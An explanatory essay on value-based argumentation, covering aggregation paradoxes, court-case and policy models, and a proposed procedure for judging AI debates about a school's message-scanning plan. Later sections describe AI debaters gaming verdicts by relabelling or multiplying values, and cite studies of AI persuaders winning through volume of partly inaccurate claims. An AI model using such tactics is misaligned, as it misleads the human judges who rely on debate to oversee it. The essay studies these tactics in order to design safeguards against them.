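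Bench-Capon compares this to the common tactic of getting someone to reveal their values on an uncontroversial issue and then showing that the same values support a more debatable conclusion. But the listener can reject that conclusion and remain consistent by changing their first answer.

A player should be able to defend an objectively acceptable argument without taking a position on values, but some games make this difficult. In the red and blue cycle, where red A attacks blue B, B attacks blue C and C attacks A, both audiences accept A. A defender who asserts A cannot use B against C, because A attacks B, so in some earlier games the defender has to claim that red ranks higher. Modgil and Bench-Capon avoid this by playing the game on the rewritten framework. The defender provisionally claims that red ranks higher, and the opponent can reply only that blue does. The defender then withdraws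 the claim and uses B to defeat C. The opponent cannot object that A defeats B, because that attack fails if blue ranks higher, so the defender wins without committing to either ranking.

### Three judges, one verdict

Deliberation may fail, and a panel may still have to decide. Suppose that three arguments, X, Y and Z, promote life (L), property (P) and equality (E) respectively. X attacks Y, Y attacks Z, and Z attacks X. Each of the three judges has a complete ranking, which makes one of the attacks fail:

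| Judge | Ranking | Attack that fails | Arguments accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L, P, E | Z on X | X, Z |
| 2 | P, E, L | X on Y | X, Y |
| 3 | E, L, P | Y on Z | Y, Z |

The panel could vote on each pair of values. Judges 1 and 3 put life above property, judges 1 and 2 put property above equality, and judges 2 and 3 put equality above life. Every vote has a majority, but the results form a circle, so they do not give a ranking. If the panel applies them to the attacks anyway, all three attacks succeed. X then needs Y to defend it against Z, but X defeats Y, and the same problem arises for the other two arguments. The panel therefore accepts no arguments, although each judge accepts two.

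If the panel votes on the arguments instead, each argument gets two votes and the panel accepts all three. But these arguments attack one another, so the verdict is not conflict-free in the plain framework. Bench-Capon's rule would permit it only if all three attacks failed, which would require the panel to put property above life, equality above property and life above equality. Only one judge holds each of these preferences, and together they form another circle, so no ranking could justify accepting all three arguments.

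No ranking can satisfy both demands. Exactly two of the arguments are acceptable under each of the six complete rankings, so any verdict based on a ranking rejects an argument that two of the three judges accept. The panel must either overrule a majority on some argument or give up the requirement that a single ranking explain its verdict. A court that has to publish its reasons would struggle to defend the second option.

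Further deliberation might help the panel agree on a ranking. Suppose someone persuades judge 3 to put property above life while keeping equality first. The majority now ranks property first, equality second and life last, and the panel accepts X and Y. But judge 3 still accepts Y and Z, because Z defeats X under judge 3's new ranking too. The panel now accepts two arguments instead of none, even though no judge has changed their mind about any argument.

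### When a majority ranking overrules a majority

Voting on values and voting on arguments can disagree even when the majority preferences form a proper ranking. Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi (2019), in *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, describe three experts who have to decide whether to ban diesel cars. Four of the seven arguments are enough to explain the experts' verdicts on the ban:

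- A (environment): Diesel cars should be banned.
- B (fairness): Artisans need protection and cannot afford to change their cars.
- C (fairness): We can subsidise electric cars for artisans.
- F (economy): We cannot afford any additional costs.

F attacks C, C attacks B, and B attacks A. The table leaves out a fourth value, infrastructure, which does not affect any of these verdicts.

| Judge of the debate | Ranking | Does F defeat C? | Does B's attack on A succeed? | Verdict on the ban |
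|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Economy, fairness, environment | Yes | Yes | Reject |
| Expert 2 | Economy, environment, fairness | Yes | No | Accept |
| Expert 3 | Fairness, environment, economy | No | Yes | Accept |
| Panel, by majority on values | Economy, fairness, environment | Yes | Yes | Reject |

Two experts accept the ban, but for different reasons. Expert 2 thinks the environment matters more than the artisans' costs, and expert 3 thinks the city should pay for the artisans' new cars. Each is in a minority on the point that leads them to accept the ban, so the ban fails under the majority ranking. Lisowski and colleagues compare the general problem to the "discursive dilemma", in which a group gets one answer by voting on the premises of an argument and another by voting on its conclusion.

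### Combining rankings or combining defeats

Lisowski and colleagues study three ways of combining the experts' views before anyone works out which arguments to accept. A panel can combine the experts' rankings and use the result to decide which attacks succeed. If the experts would rather not reveal their values, the panel can ask each of them which attacks succeed and combine the answers directly. It can also recover a ranking from each expert's answers and combine those rankings.

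Combining the answers directly requires the least information, but the result may not match any ranking. Lisowski and colleagues prove that this can happen with every rule that keeps an attack when a fixed share of the experts keep it. In the case of the three judges, majority voting keeps all three attacks because each succeeds for two judges, but no complete ranking lets every attack in a circle of three different values succeed.

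More sophisticated rules do not escape the problem. Lisowski and colleagues consider three modest requirements:

- Unanimity: If an attack succeeds for every expert, it succeeds for the panel.
- Independence: Whether an attack succeeds for the panel depends only on which experts it succeeds for.
- No dictator: The panel does not simply copy the same expert every time.

They prove that no rule meets all three and always produces a result that some ranking could explain. They consider three arguments with different values, each of which attacks the other two. An expert's successful attacks then reveal the expert's whole ranking, so a rule that met the requirements for attacks would also meet them for rankings. The economist Kenneth Arrow had proved in 1951 that no such rule for rankings exists for three or more options.

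A panel that combines the rankings themselves always has a ranking to justify its verdict, but the verdict may depend on preferences that seem irrelevant. If the diesel panel uses the Borda count, each value gets one point for every value an expert ranks below it. The economy gets seven points, fairness five, the environment four and infrastructure two, so the panel rejects the ban. Expert 2 ranks fairness just above infrastructure. No attack connects those two values, so reversing them would not change expert 2's own view of the debate. But fairness would lose a point and tie with the environment. The tie-breaking rule in the example would then rank the environment higher, so B would no longer defeat A and the panel would accept the ban.

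They prove that this sensitivity disappears only if the rule for combining rankings satisfies independence. By Arrow's theorem, when there are at least three values, any such rule that also respects unanimity must have a dictator.

Recovering the rankings from the experts' answers avoids part of the difficulty. The panel decides in advance which ranking to attribute to an expert when several fit, so the same answers always lead to the same result, and a ranking always explains it. But the attributed ranking may not be the expert's own. In the diesel case, the two rankings that fit expert 2's answers lead the panel to opposite verdicts on the ban, so whoever chooses between the rankings could decide the outcome without consulting expert 2.

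A panel could also adopt the whole ranking of its most representative member, which guarantees a coherent verdict but gives up independence. This does not help the three judges. Any two of them disagree about two of the three pairs of values, so none is more representative than the others.

These results assume that the experts agree on the arguments and on the value each one promotes, and that nobody ranks two values equally. Under these assumptions, if a dispute involves only two values and the panel has an odd number of members, one of the two possible rankings must have a majority. Everyone who holds that ranking accepts the same arguments, provided that no cycle of attacks stays within a single value. Voting on the values and voting on the arguments then give the same result.

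## Tests on court cases, public policy and bargaining games

A verdict depends on the arguments, attacks and value labels chosen for the model, as well as on the ranking supplied by a judge or panel. Researchers have modelled court cases, a policy debate and a bargaining game, usually when they already knew what the people involved had decided. A modeller who knows the outcome can adjust the arguments, labels or ranking until the model agrees with it. Two models of Hal's case gave different verdicts on the same story, so there is plenty of room for such adjustment. Matching a known outcome shows that the method can represent a dispute. Showing that it can predict one would require fixing all of these choices before learning the outcome.

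### Wild animals in court

Donald Berman and Carole Hafner proposed in 1993 that when precedents leave a case open, the court should decide it in the way that best serves the purposes of the law. Their examples were disputes over who owns a wild animal that one person pursues and another takes. In *Persuasion and Value in Legal Argument* (2005), Bench-Capon, Atkinson and Chorley put these and four later cases into a single network of 24 arguments. For each case, they remove the arguments that do not fit its facts. The plaintiff then wins if the network supports the claim that the pursuer had a right to the animal.

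In *Pierson v Post*, a New York case of 1805, Post was hunting a fox with hounds when Pierson killed it and carried it off. Four arguments are enough to show what divided the judges:

- B (clear law): Post did not possess the fox, so he had no right to it.
- E (clear law): Post's pursuit was likely to succeed, so he did possess it.
- M (clear law): Mere pursuit is not enough for possession.
- O (useful activity): A reasonable prospect of capture is enough, because the law should encourage people to hunt vermin.

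E attacks B, M attacks E, and M and O attack each other. If clear law ranks above useful activity, M defeats O and E, so B stands and Pierson wins, as the majority held. If useful activity ranks higher, O defeats M, leaving E to defeat B, and Post wins, as the dissenting judge, Livingston, wanted.

The model locates the disagreement neatly, but this is weak evidence for the method. M comes from the majority opinion and O from the dissent, so each ranking was bound to reproduce one of the two opinions. Bench-Capon and colleagues model the case again, with imaginary agents who build their arguments from the practical reasoning scheme. The main values are now public benefit, humaneness and less litigation. One agent thinks fox hunting is cruel and also finds for Pierson, so we cannot tell from the outcome alone which values decided the case.

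*Young v Hitchens* (1844) is more complicated. Young, a commercial fisherman, had almost closed his net around some fish when Hitchens went through the gap and caught them. The English court found for Hitchens. The relevant arguments are:

- B (clear law): Young did not possess the fish.
- E (clear law): Young's efforts to secure the fish were likely to succeed.
- F (economic activity): Young had a right to pursue his livelihood.
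- S (economic activity): Hitchens was competing with Young.
- T (economic activity): The competition was unfair.
- U (judicial restraint): It is not for the courts to regulate competition.

B attacks Young's claim to the fish and also attacks T. E and F attack B, S attacks E and F, T attacks S, and U attacks T.

Without U, Young wins whether the court ranks clear law or economic activity higher. If economic activity ranks higher, B cannot defeat T, so T defeats S, which lets E and F defeat B. If clear law ranks higher, S cannot defeat E, and E defeats B. Hitchens therefore needed U. If judicial restraint ranks above economic activity, U defeats T, and S can then defeat the arguments that protect Young's claim. If economic activity ranks above restraint, U's attack fails and Young wins. Atkinson and Bench-Capon conclude that a later court might overturn the decision, because attitudes to the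 regulation of competition change.

Their explanation omits the condition that S can defeat E only if clear law does not rank above economic activity. With this condition, only one of the six rankings gives the actual verdict. That ranking places clear law last, which is odd for a court that declined to make new law. We can avoid this problem by adding M, the rule from *Pierson* that mere pursuit is not enough, because M defeats E under every ranking.

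| Ranking, highest value first | Winner without M | Winner with M |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint, economic activity, clear law | Hitchens | Hitchens |
| Restraint, clear law, economic activity | Young | Hitchens |
| Clear law, restraint, economic activity | Young | Hitchens |
| Clear law, economic activity, restraint | Young | Hitchens |
| Economic activity, restraint, clear law | Young | Young |
| Economic activity, clear law, restraint | Young | Young |

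Both versions can reproduce the 1844 decision, but they disagree under half of the rankings. Without M, ranking economic activity above restraint is enough to reverse the case, but with M, economic activity must also rank above clear law.

Researchers are similarly free to choose which value they label a decision with. In *Keeble v Hickergill* (1707), Hickergill maliciously fired guns to scare ducks away from Keeble's pond, and the court found for Keeble. Berman and Hafner explained the decision by the fact that Keeble sold the ducks, which was a valuable economic activity. Other researchers prefer the explanation that Keeble was on his own land. Both explanations fit the decision, but only the first would support a claim by someone who hunts ducks for a living on open land.

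Programs that learn preferences from precedents come closer to predicting decisions. Bench-Capon and colleagues describe one called AGATHA, which treats each relevant feature of a case as a reason to decide for one side and links it to a value. In trade secrets law, for instance, a plaintiff's security measures favour the plaintiff, because people should take reasonable steps to protect their own interests. When a precedent contains reasons for both sides, the decision shows which values the court preferred. The program can then apply that preference to combinations of features that no court has considered.

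AGATHA's theories were over 90% accurate, comparable to the best technique then reported. But the scoring method that guides its search runs each theory on the full set of background cases, including those used to build it, and counts an abstention as half a correct answer. A theory that decided 80 of 100 cases correctly and abstained on the rest would score 90. A stronger test would hide some decisions until the theory was complete. Even a good result on such a test would mainly support the idea that values explain legal decisions, because AGATHA uses values to order rules and does not calculate which arguments survive attack.

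### Speed cameras

The UK speed-camera debate has no outcome to match. The full model that Atkinson and Bench-Capon use draws on responses to a government consultation paper. The government can install speed cameras, educate drivers or do nothing. The model has seven arguments about these options:

- C1 (life): Install cameras, because fewer people will die.
- C2 (compliance): Install cameras, because drivers will obey the speed limit.
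- C3 (budget): Install cameras, because they will help the budget if drivers keep speeding.
- E1 (life): Educate drivers, because fewer people will die.
- E2 (compliance): Educate drivers, because they will obey the speed limit.
- P (freedom): Do not install cameras, because they intrude on privacy.
- K (budget): Do not educate drivers, because it costs money.

P attacks the arguments for cameras and K attacks those for education. C1 and C2 each attack E1 and E2, which attack them back. There are also factual objections about how drivers will respond. Atkinson and Bench-Capon assume that drivers will slow down and that this will save lives, which removes C3.

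If compliance ranks last, P defeats C2 and K defeats E2. The decision then depends on whether C1 and E1 survive. C1 survives if life ranks above freedom, and E1 survives if life ranks above the budget.

| Ranking, highest value first | Does C1 survive P? | Does E1 survive K? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget, life, freedom, compliance | Yes | No | Install cameras |
| Budget, freedom, life, compliance | No | No | Do nothing |
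| Freedom, budget, life, compliance | No | No | Do nothing |
| Freedom, life, budget, compliance | No | Yes | Educate drivers |

Atkinson and Bench-Capon give the same results for the first two rankings, but say that the third favours education. This must be a mistake, because the third ranking puts the budget above life, so K defeats E1. The fourth ranking gives the result they describe.

The choice of cameras under the first ranking also depends on the model leaving out the cost of installing them, although it includes a cost for education. If we add the objection that cameras cost money, it defeats C1 whenever the budget ranks above life, and the government does nothing.

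Because the attacks are explicit, an error in the arithmetic is easier to find here than in an ordinary policy memo. Atkinson and Bench-Capon do not compare the model's results with a government's decision or a survey, so their work doesn't show whether the model would help a government anticipate public opinion.

They also describe PARMENIDES, an online tool that presents a proposed policy to the public as an instance of the practical reasoning scheme. Users answer questions about each part, and their answers show whether they dispute the facts, doubt that the policy would work or reject its aims. A successor, the Structured Consultation Tool, also lets people make their own proposals, which it criticises automatically. Atkinson and Bench-Capon say that value-based argumentation has proved effective in this area, but they support this with descriptions of the tools, not results from users.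 Casual users had difficulty with the earlier program based on the same scheme, so a useful trial would check whether people could find the question that expressed their objection.

### The Ultimatum Game

In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer receives a sum of money and offers part of it to a responder. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. In the results that Atkinson and Bench-Capon cite, most proposers offer 40 to 50%, and about half of responders reject offers below 30%. If people cared only about money, responders would accept any positive offer, so proposers would offer as little as possible. Fear of refusal cannot fully explain the generous offers, because in the Dictator Game, where the other player cannot refuse, 79% of participants in one study still gave something away and 20% gave half.

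Atkinson and Bench-Capon add values such as equality, generosity and each player's contentment. A responder who receives an insulting offer can accept it for the money or reject it out of pride, depending on which value ranks higher. This accounts for both reactions but does not explain why about half of responders refuse, because we could fit any rate of refusal by assuming a suitable mixture of rankings.

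Some rankings have testable consequences. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea rejected some offers above half, as well as some low ones. In the model, a responder rejects an offer above half only if they rank equality above both their own money and the other player's. Someone with that ranking should also reject an offer of 45%, so researchers could test the explanation using records of how the same people responded to slightly unequal offers.

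The main comparison uses data from 15 small-scale societies, where average offers ranged from 26 to 58%. The researchers who collected the data found that offers were higher where people cooperated more in their work and traded more in markets. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value Based Reasoning and the Actions of Others* (2016), turned these ways of life into three profiles. Each profile gives the values numerical weights instead of a ranking:

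- Cooperative: generosity 1, own money 0.3.
- Used to trade: the responder's contentment 1, own money 0.3.
- Neither: own money 1.

Let *p* be the chance that the responder accepts, and measure the proposer's money by the share kept. For the cooperative profile, an equal split is worth 1 + 0.15*p*, because the offer is generous whether or not the responder accepts it. An offer of 60% is worth 1 + 0.12*p*. An offer of 40% is worth only 0.18*p*, because it does not count as generous in the model. These figures leave out the loss of money from a refusal, which is the same for every offer. The equal split is best for any given positive *p*. The trading profile also leads to an equal split, while the third leads to a low offer.

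This agrees with the broad pattern, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon took the profiles from descriptions of daily life rather than simply inferring them from the offers. But the original researchers had already found that cooperation and trade explained the offers, and the model builds in that finding by including a value for each. The profiles also produce only two different predictions for 15 societies. The model predicts an equal split for the Lamelara, whale hunters who serve as the example of a cooperative society, but they offered 58% on average, which falls in the model's category of very high offers.

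Atkinson and Bench-Capon call these results preliminary. In their later chapter, they report that a 2018 study using profiles for the three ways of life predicted offers and refusals very close to the data. Their earlier paper also proposes a better test, which would use a questionnaire to find out people's values and then check whether those values predict how the same people play.

### Asking people which arguments they accept

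In *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength*, Bodanza and Freidin (2023) asked students in Argentina with no training in logic which values a set of arguments promoted, how important those values were, and which arguments conflicted with or defeated others. They used each student's answers to predict which arguments that student would accept. The researchers wrote the arguments, but they took the value labels and preferences from the students instead of choosing them to fit the result.

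One experiment gave 56 students two arguments. Argument A was that a defendant should be convicted because the evidence showed guilt. Argument B was that the evidence had been obtained illegally and so could not be used. If B attacks A and A does not attack B, every audience should accept B. Only 27% of the students chose B alone as the winner and 14% chose both arguments, while 45% chose A alone.

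The answers also bear on the dispute about reductions. Nine students labelled the arguments as expected and considered evidence more important than legality. Bench-Capon's rule predicts that they would accept both arguments, while reversing the attack predicts that they would accept only A. Eight chose only A. This favours reversal, but nine is a very small sample, and asking for the "winner" may have discouraged students from choosing an objection that they acknowledged but thought outweighed. Both rules fail elsewhere in the same experiment. Of 14 students who labelled the arguments as expected but considered the values equally important, nine chose only A, although both rules predict B.

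Bodanza and Freidin compared the full method's predictions with the simpler prediction that people accept the arguments whose values they prefer, regardless of which arguments attack them. The table shows the share of correct predictions in the first three experiments.

| Experiment | Full method | Preferred values only |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin case, first version | 70% | 72% |
| Insulin case, second version | 69% | 63% |
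| Illegally obtained evidence | 49% | 60% |

The difference in the first row is too small to mean much, and the other two differences point in opposite directions. On this evidence, calculating which attacks succeed does not reliably improve predictions of what people accept. Bodanza and Freidin do not think this refutes the method as a standard for good reasoning, because people often depart from such standards. A judge could still use it to work out what a ranking of values commits them to, but should not expect an untrained audience to reach the same verdict unaided.

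Some of the theory's predictions may have failed because the list of arguments was incomplete. The insulin experiments used the four-argument version of Hal's case, with a woman called Martina in Hal's place. In theory, every audience should accept Christie's argument about poverty because nothing attacks it, but only 1% of students accepted it in the first experiment and 4% in the second. When Bodanza and Freidin asked the second group whether an important argument was missing, 11 of the 62 students objected to Christie's argument or defended the duty to replace the insulin. Several pointed out that Carla might need it to stay alive, which is the attack missing from Bench-Capon's longer version of the case.

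## Judging an AI debate when values conflict

Judges who simply vote for the winner of a debate may not be following their own values. The Argentine students, for instance, often rejected arguments that their stated values committed them to accept. An alternative is to ask judges how they rank the values and then calculate which arguments each ranking supports. There seems to be no published experiment that does this for debates between AI systems. But the formal work supplies the parts, and one could combine them in six steps:

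1. List the arguments in the debate and the attacks between them, and let both debaters propose corrections.
2. Label each argument with the value it promotes or protects. Use the label "fact" only for claims that evidence could settle.
3. Settle the factual disputes. If the evidence does not settle one, keep both versions and calculate the results for each.
4. State which audiences count and why, and find out how they rank the values.
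5. Calculate which arguments each audience accepts.
6. Report each claim as accepted by all the audiences, by some or by none. If only some accept it, name the preferences that decide the matter.

This procedure is built from the theory, and nobody has shown that it works in practice. Steps 2, 4 and 5 apply Bench-Capon's definitions, and step 3 follows his advice to settle the facts first. The organisers should choose the audiences and the list of values before the debate, so that nobody can pick them to get the result they want.

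### Scanning pupils' messages

Suppose that a school is considering software that scans messages on pupils' school accounts for signs of self-harm. Two AI systems debate the plan before the school's governors, and the record begins with three arguments:

- P (safety): The school should scan the messages, because staff could then reach pupils at risk in time.
- Q (privacy): Scanning would open pupils' private conversations to adults.
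- R (privacy): Pupils would keep enough privacy, because staff would see only the messages that the software flags.

Q attacks P, and R attacks Q. Since Q and R have the same value, R defeats Q whichever value a governor ranks first. This leaves nothing to defeat P, so every governor accepts P and R. They can approve the plan without agreeing whether safety matters more than privacy.

The result depends on R's label. Suppose the person labelling the arguments thinks the main benefit of showing staff only flagged messages is saving them time, and so labels R "cost". There are now three values, which can be ranked in six ways. For a governor who puts privacy first, R no longer defeats Q, and Q defeats P. In the other four rankings, safety or cost ranks above privacy. If safety does, Q's attack on P fails, and if cost does, R defeats Q. P therefore survives under four of the six rankings instead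 of all of them, even though the arguments themselves haven't changed.

Now restore R's original label and add a factual argument that the governors have checked and accepted:

- S (fact): The software flags so many harmless messages that staff would read much of what pupils write.

S defeats R under both rankings, so nothing answers Q. A governor who ranks safety above privacy still accepts P, because Q's attack fails. One who ranks privacy above safety rejects it. The report would say:

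- Accepted by all: Q and S.
- Accepted by some: P, if safety ranks above privacy.
- Accepted by none: R.

The governors agree that scanning would intrude on pupils' privacy and disagree only about whether safety justifies it. (This follows Bench-Capon's rule of deleting attacks on preferred arguments. If the school kept those attacks, no governor would accept P.)

Reporting only the winner would convey much less. If three of five governors put safety first, scanning wins by three votes to two, but the result would not show that all five rejected R because of the false alarms. That is useful to know, because the two governors who voted against the plan might support it if the software were better.

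The calculation can also show whose decision depends on a factual dispute. Suppose the supporter of scanning answers S with an argument, T, that the software flagged fewer than one message in a thousand at another school. S and T attack each other. Governors who rank safety above privacy accept P whether S or T is right, while the others accept it only if T is right. If every governor puts safety first, the school can decide on scanning without investigating the false alarms. Calculating both versions before looking for more evidence may therefore save work.

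Declaring a single winner does help in training, where each debater needs a score. A developer could score only the claims on which all audiences agree, but then a debater about to lose a point under every ranking could avoid the loss by making the point contested. The opponent of scanning could do this by relabelling R as "cost", because Q would then survive whenever privacy ranks above cost. Scoring debaters by the share of rankings that support them would reward them for adding values.

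### Choosing labels to win

Debaters who understand the procedure can try to influence the labels as well as the arguments. The table shows how various changes affect the case for scanning.

| Version of the debate | Rankings under which an argument for scanning survives | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q and R as first labelled | 2 of 2 | None |
| R labelled "cost" | 4 of 6 | Privacy is not first |
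| Q labelled "trust" | 4 of 6 | Trust is not first |
| Q labelled "fact" | 0 of 2 | None |
| S added | 1 of 2 | Safety above privacy |
| S and an argument for scanning from learning added | 4 of 6 | Privacy is not first |
| U added (see below) | 1 of 2 | Safety above privacy |
| U added, R labelled "fact" | 2 of 2 | None |

An opponent of scanning wants Q to have a different value from R, because R then no longer defeats Q under every ranking. The opponent might say that Q is about pupils' trust in the school. It would help the opponent even more to have Q labelled "fact", on the grounds that the software would in fact read private messages. R could then never defeat Q, and Q would defeat P under every ranking. But Q counts against scanning only because privacy matters, and evidence about the software cannot show how much privacy matters.

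The supporter can play the same trick with R. Suppose the opponent replies:

- U (privacy): A conversation is no longer private once software reads it, whoever sees the result.

U attacks R and has the same value, so it defeats R under both rankings. If the supporter gets R labelled "fact", on the ground that staff do see only flagged messages, U's attack fails and every governor accepts P again. Yet U's attack is on the claim that limiting what staff see is enough to protect privacy, not on the claim about what they see.

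Appealing to extra values also helps a debater, just as it does when someone splits an argument into one for each value. After S has defeated R, the supporter can add that pupils who get help early miss fewer lessons, which promotes learning. An argument for scanning then survives unless privacy ranks first. Debaters may add values without intending it as a tactic. Li and colleagues report that AI debaters already spread their appeals over more values than people do.

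A developer could also steer the values a debater mentions. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had language models discuss everyday moral dilemmas. When they told the models to emphasise empathy and understanding, the models appealed to that value 20 to 40% more, but the course of the debates hardly changed.

As a safeguard, someone other than the debaters could assign the labels without knowing which side each label helps, but independent labellers disagree. Sachdeva and van Nuenen used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose up to five values for each statement from a list of 48. They compared its choices with a person's by dividing the number of values both had chosen by the number either had chosen. The average was 0.53, so if each chose five values, they typically shared three or four. When the researchers ran the model again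 with different settings, it scored only 0.64 against its own earlier choices.

The organisers should therefore test the verdicts with other plausible labels, and in a long debate they could concentrate on the doubtful labels. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) develops ways to predict which arguments people will disagree about when they identify the values an argument appeals to. Predicting the disagreement directly worked much better than predicting the values and inferring disagreement from them. The organisers could use these predictions to choose which arguments to send to additional labellers.

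A list of values fixed in advance may leave out a real concern. Pupils might, for example, lose trust in a school that scanned their messages, even if no private information reached staff. A reasonable compromise is to let a debater add a value only by describing a case in which it and the existing values would favour different choices. Reporting which value preferences decide the outcome is also more helpful than reporting a percentage, because a governor who puts privacy first can see that the argument from learning does not affect their conclusion.

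To decide whether a claim should be labelled "fact", the organisers could ask what evidence would show it to be false. A count of the messages that staff read could refute the factual part of R, but it could not settle whether U is right. The organisers should therefore make the factual part a separate argument and leave the label "privacy" on the claim that pupils would keep enough privacy.

### Can a language model extract the arguments?

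Listing every argument and attack in a long debate is slow, so organisers would probably give the job to a language model. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) tested how well models follow the structure of a debate. They used 19 debates of about 13 arguments each from online encyclopedias of pro and con arguments, and the three acts of the jury-room play *Twelve Angry Men*, with 39, 33 and 11 arguments. Both collections record which arguments attack or support which others. Four models saw only the text of the arguments and had to rank the arguments by how well they stood up in the debate.

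The researchers compared these rankings with the scores from a formal method called QuAD. They gave every argument a starting score of 0.5, which QuAD lowers if the argument has strong attackers and raises if it has strong supporters. They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. With plain instructions, the models averaged 0.11 on both collections. With three worked examples of step-by-step analysis, the averages rose to 0.46 for the encyclopedia debates and 0.35 for the play.

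The models also relied on the order of the arguments. Sanayei and colleagues shuffled the arguments for one model, Llama 3 70B, without changing any attack or support, so the QuAD scores stayed the same. With the worked examples, the model's correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on the encyclopedia debates and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play.

The models did better when asked to list the attacks and supports. Their best average F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.71 for the encyclopedia debates and 0.59 for the play. Those scores are still too low to use a model's list without checking it. If the model missed R's attack on Q, the governors would appear to disagree about scanning when they do not.

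All four models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better. QuAD also differs from value-based argumentation in giving graded scores and having no audiences. But given a complete record, an ordinary program can calculate exactly which arguments survive, so there is little reason to ask a language model to guess. The model should instead draft the record, which the debaters and judges can then correct.

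### Settling facts before judges who disagree

Step 3 assumes that people with different outlooks can agree on the facts. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested whether debate helps with this. They recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged claims, for example that home-made cloth masks block fewer viruses and bacteria than surgical masks. They gave an answer, spent three rounds questioning two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o that argued for opposite answers, and then answered again. In other sessions they questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for an answer chosen at random.

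| Judges | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |

Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about seven points, so opposed beliefs did not prevent them from learning from the same exchange. But for the sceptical group, the advantage over a single adviser was too small to rule out chance. The judges were still wrong in three out of ten debates, and such errors are serious because every audience has to rank facts first. The two groups differed in their beliefs about the world, and every claim had a correct answer, so the experiment did not test conflicts of value.

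*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments that suggests how a debater might get false claims accepted. The experiments compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours researching them. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

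The main reason seems to be the amount of information. AI replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to the length and speed of human replies, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. They also compared 13 groups of conversations, which differed in who was persuading and under what conditions. The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between the groups, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

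The listeners were poor at detecting falsehoods. The correlation between a persuader's share of inaccurate claims and listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up was 0.05. Each conversation had only one persuader, whereas in a debate the other side could point out false claims. But a debater that makes 37 claims may need only one to go unanswered. If that claim is accepted as fact and attacks the other side's main argument, it decides the debate for every audience.

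Organisers could therefore limit the number of factual arguments each side may enter and require a source for each. They could also treat a factual claim as unsettled until the opponent has had time to check it. The effects on opinion mostly faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, but that would not help governors who vote on the day of the debate.

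### Whose ranking does an AI judge use?

An AI judge that only names a winner has to resolve conflicts between values somehow, and its users may not know how. The nearest thing to a direct test of value-based verdicts on AI debates shows how much this can matter. Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, built a system in which AI agents with different philosophical outlooks challenge one another's beliefs. A separate model judges each challenge and reply. It gives each side a logic score *L* and an ethics score *E*, both between 0 and 1, and combines them as

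*score* = *wL* + (1 − *w*)*E*,

where *w* is the weight on logic. The side with the higher score wins the exchange if its lead is large enough. Otherwise the judge leaves the exchange unresolved.

In one experiment, an empiricist agent and a supernaturalist agent debated whether free will exists, ten times under each of three settings. The empiricist did better when the judge considered only logic or combined logic with duty-based ethics. The supernaturalist did better when the judge considered only ethics, although its arguments were similar.

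Changing the judge's standards thus reversed the result. But the judge did not use a ranking of values to decide which attacks succeed, and the researchers did not report which claims survived under all three settings. The question was also a poor test of value conflicts. People cannot choose whether free will exists, so letting ethical principles alone settle the question resembles the wishful thinking that Bench-Capon's rule about facts is meant to exclude.

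Other researchers have tried to measure the priorities models already have. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) presents models with 3,000 dilemmas that set 16 values against one another. According to *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the test, each dilemma counts as a match won by the value behind the chosen action, and a rating system like the one used in chess turns the results into a ranking. The models generally gave privacy a high priority and creativity a low one.

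A judge with these priorities might well reject scanning once S has defeated R. Governors who saw only the result could then mistake the model's preference for a finding about the plan. But the ratings are averages over many situations, so they do not show that a model would protect a pupil's privacy when the pupil's life is at risk. The models' priorities also changed depending on whether a choice affected humans or other AI systems.

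*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) infers preferences differently, by asking a model for 5, 10 or 20 arguments, with those for its most preferred values first, and ranking each value by its position in the list. If the two methods ranked the same model's values differently, organisers would have good reason not to let that model name the winner.

The order in which AI judges speak can also change their verdicts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen took 1,000 contested dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Pairs of models chose among five verdicts about who was to blame and had up to four rounds to agree. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered at the same time, they agreed in the first round in 66% of cases. When they took turns, that figure was almost 90% if Claude went first and about 40% if GPT-4.1 did.

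When the models answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in at most 3.1% of dilemmas, compared with 28 to 41% for Claude and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. But it often followed a verdict that another model had just given. In the researchers' statistical model, each such verdict in the same round raised the odds that GPT-4.1 would agree about ninefold, but made almost no difference for Claude.

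Judges in the six-step procedure should therefore state their value rankings before they hear anyone else's. A program would then calculate the verdicts, so the order of speaking could not affect that step. The debaters could still legitimately influence the rankings by giving reasons, but it would be worrying if they did so by sheer volume.

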